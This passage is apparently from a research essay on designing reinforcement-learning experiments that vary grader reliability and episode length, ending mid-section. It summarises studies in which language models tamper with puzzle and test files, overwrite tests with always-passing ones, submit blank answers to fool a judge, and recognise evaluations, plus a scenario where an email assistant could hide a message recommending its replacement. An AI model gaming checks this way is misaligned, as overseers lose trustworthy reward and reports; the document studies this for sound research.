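Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed their experiment to keep the two apart. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health questions, with a language model judging the answers. In each run, a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a certain feature, either particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a rigid format. They tested each of the four features on both tasks, making eight runs. They logged the bonus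 separately, so there was no doubt that it was available.

The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting at steps 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478. Stopping every run at step 300 would have revealed this in only three. The policy exploited blessings on the health questions but not in instruction following, and the reverse was true of the format, so whether a policy exploits a flaw depends on the task as well as the flaw.

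Wang and colleagues also checked whether, during the first 60 steps, successful answers were more likely than unsuccessful ones to have the feature. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. The features it exploited within about 120 steps were roughly as common in both. This resembles the finding about conditional advantage, although it comes from six runs of one model and the order isn't perfect.

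They also asked the original model to produce each feature on request. It produced particular words every time but the rigid format only 66% of the time, and exploitation of the format grew more slowly once it had begun. This check adds little work to any exploit test. If the starting policy can't produce an exploit even when asked, its failure to pick up the exploit in training is weak evidence that the grader is safe for a stronger policy.

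The model's earlier training can matter more than the flaw. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle, the file that defined it and the file that tested the solution. A model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with either file. Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to tamper.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 worked solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which happened to contain tampering, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Two of the six tampered in 80% to 90% of episodes at their peak, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. One of these two hardly tampered when they removed the tampering examples before fine-tuning it. All arms of an experiment should therefore start from the same checkpoint, and the exploit collection must stay out of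 the policy's training data.

Uptake can also fall and then return. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) trained two small models on programming problems and let them overwrite the tests. For about ten steps, the models often tried this and failed, because their replacement tests still rejected their own programs. They went back to honest attempts until about step 25, then overwrote the tests again, this time with ones that always passed. A check at step 20 would have suggested that the models had stopped trying to exploit the flaw.

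The models' return to tampering depended on how much reward they could earn honestly. On easier problems, one of the two models never went back to it. An arm with harder tasks could therefore have more uptake even if the grader were identical. Uptake could also depend on whether a model recognizes a flaw as planted, which needs a separate check.

Even if a model fully adopts an exploit, that doesn't establish how much harm the flaw did. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker on every tenth step, the flawed checker's false-positive rate usually still rose to 1. But in the runs that would otherwise have plateaued, the models learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, and their accuracy kept improving.

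### What an incomplete collection can show

Nobody can collect every exploit. The policy makes thousands of attempts per hour and may find one that people and searches have missed. The test therefore gives only a lower bound on the grader's weakness, and a grader that rejects every held-out exploit may still accept others.

Testing on a few held-out types also gives weak statistical evidence. Suppose a grader rejects every exploit from eight held-out types. Even if the eight were a random sample of all possible types, up to 31% of types could fool it, at the 95% confidence level. Testing a thousand variants of each type would not change this. And a collection of exploits is not a random sample, since people and search programs find some types far more easily than others.

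Li and colleagues' training runs show the objection at work. They trained a small policy on mathematics with the unhardened Qwen3-30B judge, and in five of ten runs it collapsed into collecting large numbers of undeserved rewards. Across these runs and a second set on easier problems, 88% of the undeserved rewards went to blank answers, which were not in the exploit collection. Hardening nearly eliminated them anyway, and none of the ten runs with the hardened judge collapsed. The collection was incomplete, but it was still good enough to produce a much better grader. (Half of the unhardened runs didn't collapse either, so one run per arm would be a poor measure of uptake.)

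By contrast, another judge accepted less than 4% of the collected exploits on every dataset and would have passed most reasonable tests. But all five runs collapsed when Li and colleagues used it to train a policy. If a solution was cut off before reaching an answer, the judge made up an answer and then accepted the solution.

Because the result is only a lower bound, a difference between arms on the tested exploit types does not show which grader is weaker overall. The researcher can reduce this uncertainty by reading highly rewarded outputs from every arm and testing all the graders on any new exploit found there. The report should list these exploits in a separate column, because the training runs selected them. The collection of exploits should also include unfinished answers, especially if the arms have different length caps, since a lower cap will produce more of them.

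## How long the episodes really were

The number of answers a cap cuts off depends on how long the policy would have continued without it. The configuration file doesn't contain that length, so the researcher has to measure episode length during training, just like the grader's error rate.

An episode's realized length is how long it actually was, whatever its cap. Its required length is how long a competent policy would need to complete the task. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into one of eighty, so a long episode may be a sign of errors rather than of a long task. In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated software company needed to ask a colleague where some code was, but asked the wrong person and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

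### Why a higher cap may not lengthen episodes

A model that writes a single answer normally ends the episode itself by producing an end-of-sequence token. The maximum length applies only if the model hasn't stopped by then (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). An agent with tools similarly ends the episode by submitting its work. In both cases, the maximum shortens only the episodes that would have run past it.

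Suppose an agent stops at each step with probability 0.1. The chance that an episode reaches step k is 0.9 to the power k − 1, and adding up these chances as far as the cap H gives the mean realized length:

$$\text{mean length} = \sum_{k=1}^{H} 0.9^{\,k-1} = \frac{1 - 0.9^H}{0.1}$$

The cap-hit rate, the share of episodes that the cap ends, is 0.9^H. The table also includes an agent that stops with probability 0.02.

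| Cap | Mean length (stops at 0.1) | Cap-hit rate | Mean length (stops at 0.02) | Cap-hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 59% | 4.8 | 90% |
| 20 | 8.8 | 12% | 16.6 | 67% |
| 100 | 10.0 | below 0.01% | 43.4 | 13% |

For the first agent, raising the cap from 20 to 100 lengthens the average episode by only 14%. The median is seven steps under both caps. The change affects only the 12% of episodes that would have hit the lower cap, and these run for another ten steps on average. If the outcome is the same in both arms, the researcher has learned very little about episodes five times as long, because hardly any episodes were that long.

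For the second agent, the same change in the cap makes the average episode 2.6 times as long. Training can turn one kind of agent into the other, so the actual difference in average episode length between two arms can grow or shrink during a run even if both caps stay fixed.

Training can substantially change how many tool calls an agent makes. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, counted the calls that Qwen3-8B made on test questions before and after training with different methods. On six mathematics benchmarks, training with GRPO reduced the calls from 1,631 to 220. On two benchmarks of knowledge questions, GRPO barely changed the number, from 428 to 440. The paper's own method, which gives each turn its own advantage, reduced the calls on mathematics to 771 but raised those on knowledge questions to 1,480.

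These counts come from tests, and tool calls are only one component of episode length. But the study compared training methods without trying to vary length, so length is partly an outcome of training. Two arms that differ only in their graders may therefore end up with episodes of different lengths.

### Turns, tokens and minutes

An episode can be long in one unit and short in another. The units Wang and colleagues list include loop iterations, tool calls, tokens, clock time and changes to outside systems. Training systems often cap several of these at once, and an episode ends at the first cap it reaches.

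*FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in software repositories. Each attempt was limited to 65,536 tokens, 100 tool interactions and 1,800 seconds. If each interaction takes 30 seconds, the time limit ends the attempt after 60 interactions, so raising the interaction cap from 100 to 200 doesn't make the episode longer. A slower server could also shorten the episodes in one arm even if its configuration didn't change.

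The paper compares ordinary GRPO with its own method, FC-SWE. When an attempt fails, FC-SWE shows the model the failed code and the test results, then gives it a second attempt. Both methods had the same caps. The averages are per attempt, over training steps 61 to 70.

| | GRPO | FC-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with a tool call | 60.4 | 62.0 |
| Tokens generated by the model | 17,800 | 16,200 |
| Attempts that reached the token limit | 10.5% | 5.2% |

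FC-SWE's attempts had 3% more turns and 9% fewer generated tokens, and about half as many reached the token limit. These results are compatible because the measures count different things. The number of turns includes invalid tool calls. The token limit covers the prompt and tool output, which the count of generated tokens excludes. An attempt with 16,200 generated tokens reaches the limit only if about three quarters of its tokens came from the prompt and tool output.

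Liufu and colleagues call the last measure logged truncation and explain that it doesn't cover attempts that ended at 100 interactions. It also doesn't distinguish all the reasons attempts ended. The 5.2% is therefore not the full cap-hit rate, which could be higher. The two columns also describe different kinds of attempts, since FC-SWE's averages include second attempts. Counting length per bug instead of per attempt would make FC-SWE's episodes look considerably longer, because it sometimes uses two attempts where GRPO uses one.

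Changing the unit of length can reverse which agent has the longer episodes. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, trained a nine-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching the web. To save space, they kept only the five most recent tool results in full and replaced older ones with a short marker. In tests, this agent averaged 54.9 tool calls per episode, 86% more than the 29.5 made by an agent trained with all results kept. But its context at the end of an episode held 19,303 tokens, 62% fewer than the other agent's 51,255.

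Nong and colleagues also tried a version that abandons an episode when the response reaches 32,768 tokens and starts again from the original question, up to three times. Training uses only the part after the last restart. An episode can generate about 98,000 tokens that never enter the training data, so they count generated and retained length separately. The retained length is needed to check what the policy learned from, and the generated length to work out how much compute the episode used.

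The researcher should choose the main unit of episode length before the run, based on the claim the experiment is meant to test. If the claim is about how many chances the policy has to find a flaw in its environment, turns or tool calls make more sense than tokens. If the claim is about long reasoning, generated tokens are better.

### What to log

The mean length of each arm is not enough to establish what the policy experienced. The log needs the following for every episode:

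- **Length in every relevant unit**, including both generated and total tokens, so that the researcher can plot the full distribution for each arm at each stage of training.
- **The version of the policy that produced it.** In some systems, short episodes finish and update the policy while long ones are still running, as Li and colleagues describe. A long episode may therefore enter training several updates after it began.
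- **The reason it ended**, with separate codes for the model finishing, the environment finishing, each cap, each timeout and a crash.
- **Whether it succeeded**, so that the lengths of successes and failures can be compared separately.

The cap-hit rate should come from the recorded reasons for each episode's ending. Counting the episodes whose length equals the cap overstates the rate, because an agent can also choose to stop at the last permitted step. In the example with a cap of 20, 13.5% of episodes last exactly 20 steps, but the cap ended only 12.2%. With a cap of 5, the figures are 66% and 59%.

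Recording why an episode ended takes care, because a failed episode can look like a finished one. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of a multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. If the log had recorded only whether there was a final answer, all 26 would have looked like normal endings.

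Measuring episode length separately for successes and failures helps explain changes in the mean. Suppose that successes take 10 turns and failures take 40, perhaps because the agent repeats the same steps when it is stuck. If the success rate rises from 20% to 70%, the mean length falls from 34 turns to 19, although neither kind of episode has become shorter. A researcher who saw only the means might think that the policy had learned to work faster.

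### Lengths that the cap conceals

When an episode hits the cap, the researcher doesn't know how long it would have lasted without the cap. Statisticians call such a measurement censored. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends.

Censoring doesn't affect a check on delivery, which needs the length of the episodes that the policy trained on. In the example, the mean of 8.8 steps under a cap of 20 describes those episodes accurately. But it underestimates how long the agent would continue without a cap, which is ten steps on average. Leaving out the capped episodes makes the estimate worse, because the rest average only 7.2 steps.

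If the agent is equally likely to stop at every step, we can correct for the cap by dividing the total number of steps by the number of episodes the agent ended itself. A thousand episodes under the cap of 20 would contain about 8,784 steps and 878 such endings, which gives the correct mean length of 10.0. But real agents are probably more likely to stop at some points than at others, and then the correction can be badly wrong.

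It is safer to calculate the share of episodes that continue past each step up to the cap, which requires no assumption about what would have happened after it. In the example, 59% of episodes continue past step 5 and 35% past step 10, whether the cap is 20 or 100. If two arms with those caps differ at step 10, the cap can't have caused the difference by cutting episodes off, because neither cap has been reached. The policies must be behaving differently, either because training has changed them or because agents that know their limit pace themselves to it.

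The share of long-arm episodes that run past the short arm's cap is also worth reporting, because only those episodes contain steps that the cap would have cut off.

Censoring can also affect training if the cap depends on measured lengths. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that adjusts the cap during training. It takes the 90th percentile of the lengths of recent successful episodes, adds ten turns, and moves the cap part of the way towards the result. Without the ten extra turns, the cap sank to 6.8 turns and the success rate was 15%, compared with 39% for the full version. No successful episode can be longer than the current cap, so the 90th percentile alone can lower the cap but cannot raise it, even if the agent might have succeeded on longer tasks.

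### Two context budgets

Nong and colleagues trained their search agent once with a context budget of 64K tokens and once with 128K. In the 64K run, episodes kept hitting the limit. Responses then became much shorter, the agent used its tools much less, and the reward fell to nearly zero. In the 128K run, responses stayed longer, and the number of tool calls rose gradually and then levelled off.

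After training, the 128K model gave a valid answer 99.88% of the time and the 64K model 66.97%. On XBench, a set of search questions, the 128K model scored 59.8%, the 64K model 22.8%, and the untrained model 51.1%. Nong and colleagues don't say whether the 64K model also had the smaller budget in the tests, so being cut off during testing could explain some of its low score.

Episode lengths differed in the intended direction, but the size of the difference is unclear because the paper shows training lengths only as curves. The difference arose at first because the cap cut episodes short, and later because the policy itself produced short episodes. By the end, the arms may have differed by much more than the factor of two in their budgets. The lengths need to be separated by training step because an average over the whole run would mix these two phases.

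The budget probably applies to the full history, including tool results that were later removed, which is how Nong and colleagues define it in their formal statement of the problem. With older tool results removed, the 128K agent's final context was below 28,325 tokens in 95% of test episodes, so it would have fitted easily into 64K. But removing them shrank the context by 79% overall, so a remaining context of 19,303 tokens might correspond to a history of roughly 90,000, which would exceed the 64K budget but fit within the 128K one. A researcher who compared the budget with the remaining context would wrongly conclude that the budget had almost no effect.

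### Caps from 10 to 80 turns

Zhang and colleagues also trained models with seven billion parameters under fixed caps between 10 and 80 turns. They used two benchmarks, AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated everyday apps, and BFCL, where it calls functions over several turns. On AppWorld, the reward on validation tasks rose from about 17% with a cap of 10 to about 60% with a cap of 30, then stayed in that range up to a cap of 60. On BFCL, the reward was flat between caps of 20 and 50. They conclude that beyond a certain point, more interactions bring diminishing returns.

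The low end of this range probably did produce a real difference in length. At step 100 of training, successful AppWorld episodes took at least 9 turns, and half of them took 14 or more. A cap of 10 would have cut off most of these successful episodes.

It is much less certain that episodes became longer as the cap rose from 30 to 60, since Zhang and colleagues don't report how long episodes actually ran at each cap. Among the successful episodes, the 90th percentile was 37 turns on AppWorld and 24 on BFCL, so most needed few or none of the extra turns. Failed episodes might have used all of them. The paper mentions a twofold range in cost between those caps, which would suggest that episodes did get longer, but the caps also differ by a factor of two, so the cost range may have been calculated from the caps rather than measured.

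Results from their controller give some reason for doubt. Two runs with different settings for the extra turns ended with AppWorld caps of 22.9 and 35.9 turns (57% higher), yet both used about 370,000 tokens at step 200. There was only one run per setting, though, and the policies differed in other ways too.

The caps of 60 and 80 steps may not have taken effect. According to the paper, both benchmarks enforce a maximum of 50 steps, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they lifted this limit. If they didn't, those runs were effectively capped at 50, and the flat results above 50 are not evidence about longer episodes. Recording why each episode ended would have shown which limit applied.

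So the plateau has at least two possible explanations. Agents may have used the extra turns without benefit, or they may not have used them. Either would justify lowering the cap to save money, but only the first would support a claim about the effect of episode length.

### A cap that removes the reward

An episode can have exactly the intended length and still be useless for the experiment. Suppose a researcher caps answers at 256 tokens, but the model needs at least 300 to reach a final answer. Every answer gets cut off and receives a reward of zero, so the policy learns nothing from the rewards. The log would still show a realized length of 256 tokens in every episode, as configured.

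If another arm has a cap of 2,000 tokens and its model improves, the experiment will have compared training with no training, but the researcher might conclude that longer reasoning makes training more effective. The researcher could spot the problem from a cap-hit rate of 100% in the short arm, but not from the mean length alone.

Less extreme caps cause a weaker version of the same problem. If the cap cuts off 90% of answers and half of the rest are correct, 5% of episodes earn a reward. Assuming episodes are independent, only about a third of groups of eight would then contain any reward. When rewards are stuck at zero, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) suggests first checking the variance within groups, the code that extracts the answer and the reward for correct formatting, and the cap-hit rate is worth checking at the same stage.

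A short pilot can prevent most of these failures. The researcher runs the starting model under the highest planned cap and calculates what share of its episodes would hit each lower cap. If almost all would hit the short cap, the short arm may have too few rewards to learn from. If almost none would, the arms will start with nearly identical episodes, and the researcher needs a lower short cap or tasks that require more steps, although longer tasks may also be harder to grade. The pilot covers only the starting model, so the researcher has to recalculate these shares from the training logs as the policy changes.

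## Whether changing one factor also changed the other

Changing one factor may also have changed the other, even if the logs show that the flawed grader rewarded more wrong outputs than the reliable one and that episodes were longer under the high cap than under the low one. The high cap may have raised the grader's error rate, or the flawed grader may have shortened the episodes. In either case, the researcher could attribute an effect of one factor to the other.

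An experiment with two factors needs four contrasts. The matched contrasts are the effect of the grader setting on the grader's error rate and the effect of the episode-length cap on realized episode length. The crossed contrasts are the effect of the cap on the error rate and the effect of the grader setting on realized length.

### Four contrasts in a study of personalized advice

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, report all four for an experiment on people. They asked 240 participants to rank three stocks, discuss them with a language model that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and then rank them again. For half of the participants, the model adapted its style to their personality. For an independently chosen half, it tied its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their job or income. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how closely the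 style matched them and how much the advice drew on information about them.

| Change in | Personalized style | Personalized arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Style rating | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.91) | 0.00 (−0.40 to 0.40) |
| Argument rating | −0.35 (−0.74 to 0.03) | 2.18 (1.80 to 2.56) |

The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. Neither crossed contrast is statistically significant, but the −0.35 is not very reassuring because its interval extends to −0.74, which is larger in magnitude than the 0.51 that personalized style added to its own rating. A better check is to decide in advance how large a crossed effect would matter, then see whether the interval excludes effects of that size. Rahman and colleagues did something like this for another variable, the share of the available evidence that the model used. Language models judged this share from the transcripts, and their ratings were equivalent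 to within half a point with and without each kind of personalization.

The matched contrasts are also very unequal, although the two ratings come from different questions, so their points aren't strictly comparable. Personalized arguments raised the share of participants who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Personalized style raised it from 40.8% to 53.3%, an increase that was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Style may matter less, or the style manipulation may have been weaker. A training experiment has the same problem if it barely changes the grader's error rate but makes episodes ten times as long.

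Both kinds of personalization also shortened the conversations by about one message in twelve. Rahman and colleagues call this a side effect of the manipulations rather than a failure of randomization. That seems right, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the treatment but doesn't ensure that the treatment changes only one thing.

### The same contrasts in a training experiment

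In an invented training experiment, four arms combine a reliable or a lax grader with a cap of 10 or 50 steps.

| Arm | False-positive rate | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable grader, cap of 10 | 2% | 8 steps |
| Reliable grader, cap of 50 | 2% | 30 steps |
| Lax grader, cap of 10 | 12% | 8 steps |
| Lax grader, cap of 50 | 28% | 18 steps |

Each contrast compares the average of two arms with the average of the other two. The lax grader raises the false-positive rate by 18 points, and the high cap raises the mean episode length by 16 steps, so both factors pass the check. But the high cap also raises the false-positive rate by 8 points, and the lax grader lowers the mean length by 6 steps.

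The cap has no effect on the reliable grader's error rate but raises the lax grader's by 16 points. The averages don't show this difference, so the researcher should report all four arms as well as the contrasts.

If the model in the last arm does much worse than the others, the researcher can conclude that the lax grader did more harm when the cap was higher. That result wouldn't show that a given error rate does more harm in longer episodes, because the error rate in that arm was more than twice as high.

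### More steps, more chances to meet a flaw

Length can raise the error rate even if the grader's code is identical in every arm. Suppose that each step of an episode offers a 1% chance of meeting an exploitable flaw, independently of the other steps. The chance of meeting at least one in n steps is

$$P = 1 - 0.99^n$$

which is 9.6% for 10 steps and 63% for 100. In GRPO, what matters is whether any episode in the group finds the flaw. With groups of eight, that happens in 55% of groups at 10 steps and in nearly all of them at 100.

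The effect depends on how long episodes actually run, so raising the cap may produce little of it. For the agent in the earlier example that stops at each step with probability 0.1, raising the cap from 20 to 100 steps increases the chance of meeting a flaw only from 8.3% to 9.2%. For the agent that stops with probability 0.02, the chance rises from 15% to 32%.

A constant 1% is a crude assumption. If the flaw is in a file that the agent always opens first, episode length makes no difference. If the agent can reach the flaw only after 50 steps of work, it won't find it in a shorter episode.

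A researcher might instead lengthen episodes by choosing larger tasks, which can weaken the grader in another way. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the features without adding requirements. The gap between the two pass rates grew by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks below 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for tasks above 25,000.

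The trend is loose. For the most severe gaps (the 90th percentile), which grew by 27 points, Zhao and colleagues report an R² of 0.21, so most of the variation comes from other sources.

The number of visible tests hardly changed with the size of the task. The smaller tasks had 53 on average for about 5,100 lines of code, and the largest had 54 for about 45,600, so the tests per thousand lines fell from about ten to just over one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that interactions between features multiply much faster than the tests do. An experiment that lengthened episodes by using larger tasks would therefore also make the grader less thorough in the runs with longer episodes.

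They also tracked the gap as agents spent more steps on the same task, which comes closer to changing only episode length. The gap did not reliably close. It grew in some settings, especially among the worst cases, and stayed fairly flat with one search method. In one run, an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search also produced a 2,900-line table of memorized outputs that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. It selected the table because of its higher score on the visible tests.

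Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent had written features that worked separately but failed when combined. For example, one database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. A grader that used only the visible tests would reward both kinds of program.

SpecBench measures finished agents, and Zhao and colleagues did no training. Their results show that a fixed style of testing can miss much more on larger tasks, but not what a policy would learn from the undeserved rewards.

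### Cut-off episodes as false negatives

A low cap can create errors of the opposite kind. If the cap cuts off 20% of the episodes that would have succeeded, and the grader gives them zero, the false-negative rate against eventual success rises by 20 points. (The rise is slightly smaller if the grader already rejects some correct outputs. With a false-negative rate of 5% among the rest, the total is 24%.)

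Whether a zero for an episode cut off at ten steps is an error depends on how the researcher defines success. The zero is correct if the task is to finish within ten steps. But if the task is to solve the problem and the cap is only there to vary episode length, the zero is a false negative, and the short arm has a less reliable grader as well as shorter episodes. The researcher should state which definition applies or report the error rate under both.

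To measure eventual success, the researcher can take a random sample of cut-off episodes, restore the saved environment and the checkpoint that produced them, and let them continue under the high cap, without training on the continuations. The researcher can also cut the records of finished long-arm episodes at the short arm's cap and grade both the full and cut versions. The policy and the tasks are the same, so any difference in the verdicts comes from the cutting.

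Cutting episodes off can produce false positives too. One of the judges described earlier made up an answer for unfinished solutions and then accepted it. With a grader like that, the short-episode arm could have higher rates of both false positives and false negatives.

Some researchers mask cut-off episodes, leaving them out of the training update instead of scoring them zero. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that penalizing these episodes acts like noise in the reward, and that masking helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long.

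Masking removes the false negatives but changes what the policy trains on. Suppose 400 of 1,000 episodes would eventually succeed, and the cap cuts off 80 of those and 240 of the 600 failures. With masking, the policy trains on the remaining 680 episodes, of which 47% are successes instead of 40%. The remaining successes are also probably the shorter ones. An arm with a high cap would keep nearly all of its episodes, so the arms would differ in the amount and kind of training data.

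The result also depends on whether the masked episodes still count towards the group average. In a group of eight with two correct answers, three finished wrong answers and three episodes that were cut off, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 if all eight count, but 1.22 if only the five finished episodes do. The report should therefore specify how the code handles masked episodes and how many there were in each arm.

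### When the grader changes the length

A lax grader can shorten episodes by rewarding an agent for stopping early. If the agent gets the same reward for claiming success after three steps as for working through thirty, it may learn to claim success early. Episodes then become short even though the configured cap is still high.

The training runs described earlier that collapsed into blank answers are an extreme case. Gupta and Joshi report that the policies had settled on empty outputs within about 170 training steps. An empty output is as short as an answer can be, so the length limit no longer had any effect. A researcher who compared a short and a long arm after that point would find little difference and might conclude that length doesn't matter.

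The grader can also change episode length even if the policy learns nothing. In systems such as FC-SWE, the policy makes a second attempt if the grader rejects the first. Suppose each attempt takes 60 turns and 60% of first attempts are wrong. With a perfect grader, the average episode takes 96 turns. If the grader accepts half of the wrong first attempts, only 30% of episodes continue, and the average drops to 78 turns.

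The timing of a difference in episode length can help identify its cause. If all arms start from the same checkpoint, a difference in the first few updates probably comes from the code, and the researcher may be able to fix it. A difference that appears only later more likely comes from what the policy has learned. It may then be a result of the treatment, and preventing it could remove part of what the experiment was meant to measure.

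### Attempts to vary length alone

Even with a perfect grader, it is hard to change the length of a task without changing anything else. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained models to process tables with tools in workflows of 4, 8 or 16 actions. They used correct example actions instead of reinforcement learning, and a program verified every result exactly. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 4-action workflows completed all 20 new workflows of that length, 5 of 20 with 8 actions, and none with 16.

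A longer workflow also leaves more tables in the model's context, so this effect may not come from length alone. When Nie and colleagues showed only the contents of the tables needed for the next action, the same model completed 18 of 20 sixteen-action workflows, but that display also revealed which tables were relevant. When they showed the contents of the two newest tables instead, the model chose the right action more often but completed only 4 of 20 workflows. They acknowledge that this control does not isolate the number of decisions, because recency can also hint at relevance and the names of older tables keep accumulating.

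The amount of training also changes with episode length. Nie and colleagues gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model 800 example actions at every length, which made 200 complete workflows of four actions but only 50 of sixteen. In reinforcement learning, training runs with the same number of episodes but different episode lengths will have different numbers of steps, so the researcher has to decide whether to hold episodes or steps constant.

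In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate length from difficulty with a game in which an agent moves around a grid and works out the hidden effects of letters. They varied the number of letters from one to five and set no limit on attempts. GLM-4.5, an open model, scored 34.4% of the available points with one letter and 5.6% with five. They conclude that length, more than the difficulty of individual rules, could be the main obstacle.

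The scores don't support this very well. The maximum was 20 points per letter, so 14.1% with two letters (out of 40 points) and 5.6% with five letters (out of 100) are both about 5.6 points. The agent also earned about that many points with three and four letters. Nearly all of the decline after the first step therefore comes from dividing by a larger maximum.

Actual length also rose proportionally much less than the number of letters. An unlabeled row, which appears to give the number of tool calls, goes from 45.5 with one letter to 88.0 with five, with most of the rise by the third letter. More letters also mean more effects to disentangle and more claims for the scorer, a language model, to mark. Like SpecBench, this test used a finished model, so it gives no direct evidence about training.

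### No evidence yet from training

According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covers work up to September 2026, researchers have audited the grading of long agent tasks but have not yet studied it in training. The survey relied on keyword searches and could have missed work described in other terms. If it is right, nobody has measured how much changing grader reliability affects episode length, or the reverse, when a policy learns over long episodes. Researchers who want to vary both factors will have to estimate these effects in a pilot with all four arms.

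Workflows like those of Nie and colleagues could be a good starting point, because exact verification works equally well at every episode length. The researcher could then add grading errors at a known rate. The code should decide at random once per episode whether to add an error, since a 1% chance of error at every step would again make the grader much less reliable in the runs with long episodes.

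## Whether the model could notice a planted flaw or a cutoff

The results can mislead if the model treats a planted flaw or cutoff differently from an accidental one, even when the error rate and episode length are exactly as intended.

### Adapting to the treatment or to the experiment

The experimenter wants to measure effects of the treatment, such as a policy learning through reward to end its answers with a phrase the grader accepts, or to finish within ten steps because longer attempts earned nothing. But a policy might also leave a flaw alone because it looks like a trap, or exploit it freely because the task looks like an exercise with no real user. In either case, the policy is responding to the experiment itself, so its behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do with an accidental flaw.

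Suppose a policy would exploit an accidental flaw in 40% of episodes. If it recognizes the planted version as a test in half of the episodes, and never exploits the flaw in those, the measured rate is 20%. The count is correct, but a researcher who used it to estimate the risk from accidental flaws would underestimate that risk by half.

Psychologists have a similar problem when participants guess a study's purpose, because some then behave as they think the researcher wants, or as they think a good person would. The cues that reveal the purpose are called demand characteristics. Psychologists usually guard against them by using a cover story and asking participants afterwards what they thought was going on. Unlike these participants, a language model may go through thousands of similar episodes, so training can reinforce a habit tied to some telltale feature even if the model never produces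 a thought about being tested.

A model can notice a flaw without noticing that somebody planted it. A model that writes "these tests don't cover empty lists" has noticed a flaw, and that may be how it comes to exploit it. Noticing that the flaw was planted is a problem for the experiment only if the model would have treated a natural gap in the tests differently.

Whether the model can notice a planted flaw or a cutoff depends on what it can read. If the code flips rewards at random after an answer is finished, nothing in that episode shows the flip. An agent that opens a test file can see a flaw in it, and feedback on a failed attempt can reveal a wrong test. The researcher should list everything the model can read that differs between the arms. If only the flawed arm has an odd line in its files, suspicion will arise only in that arm, and the effect of the suspicion will be mixed up with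 the effect of the flaw.

### Cues that give a test away

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small open models whether prompts came from an evaluation or from real use, and why. A larger model sorted the explanations. Among models with fewer than five billion parameters, over 90% of the stated reasons were about the format of the task or artificial details, such as mock websites and simplified variable names. Near 12 billion parameters, this share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons referred to a benchmark the model remembered or to what it inferred the prompt was meant to test.

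They also estimated how much each prompt token contributed to the verdict in two Phi-3 models. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one. So giving the files realistic names and removing stray comments may hide a planted flaw fairly well from a small policy. A larger policy might still detect that the situation is implausible, for example if a careful grader accepts any answer containing one arbitrary word.

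Even for small models, rewriting prompts to remove the cues did not always work. It changed the verdict only 48% of the time on average for 200 prompts that the models had confidently called evaluations. These results also come from asking models outright whether they were being tested, and a model that can answer correctly when asked may never consider the question during training.

### Counting suspicion in the model's reasoning

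The simplest check is to search the policy's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) did this for finished models in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, using eight settings with an exploitable flaw. In one, a programming problem came with a unit test that expected a wrong output. In another, an email assistant could hide a message recommending its replacement. All the leading models they tested exploited flaws in most of the settings, but they voiced awareness of being evaluated at an "extremely low" rate, for which the paper gives no figure.

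Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call this a lower bound. Models may recognize a test without writing that down, and the developers of most of these models released only summaries of the reasoning or none at all. Researchers who train their own policy can read all of its written reasoning, but the policy may still recognize a test without mentioning it there.

The rate can also change during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, reported that voiced awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run. A count taken only at the start of such a run would be much too low by the end. The increase is hard to interpret, because the model may have recognized tests more often or only mentioned them more often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the same ambiguity when comparing models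 before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the models wrote more often about features of the task that made exploitation possible, but they may have used the same information before training without saying so.

A keyword search is useless for counting these remarks in a programming task, because nearly every episode will contain the word "test". A language model can instead sort the passages into those that only describe a flaw, those that call the whole task an evaluation, and those that call this particular flaw deliberate. A person can read a sample to check the sorting. The last category is the most relevant to a planted flaw. If no such remark appears in 300 independent episodes, the rate of voiced suspicion could still be as high as 1%, and the rate of unvoiced suspicion could be anything.

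### Asking a copy to pick out the planted flaw

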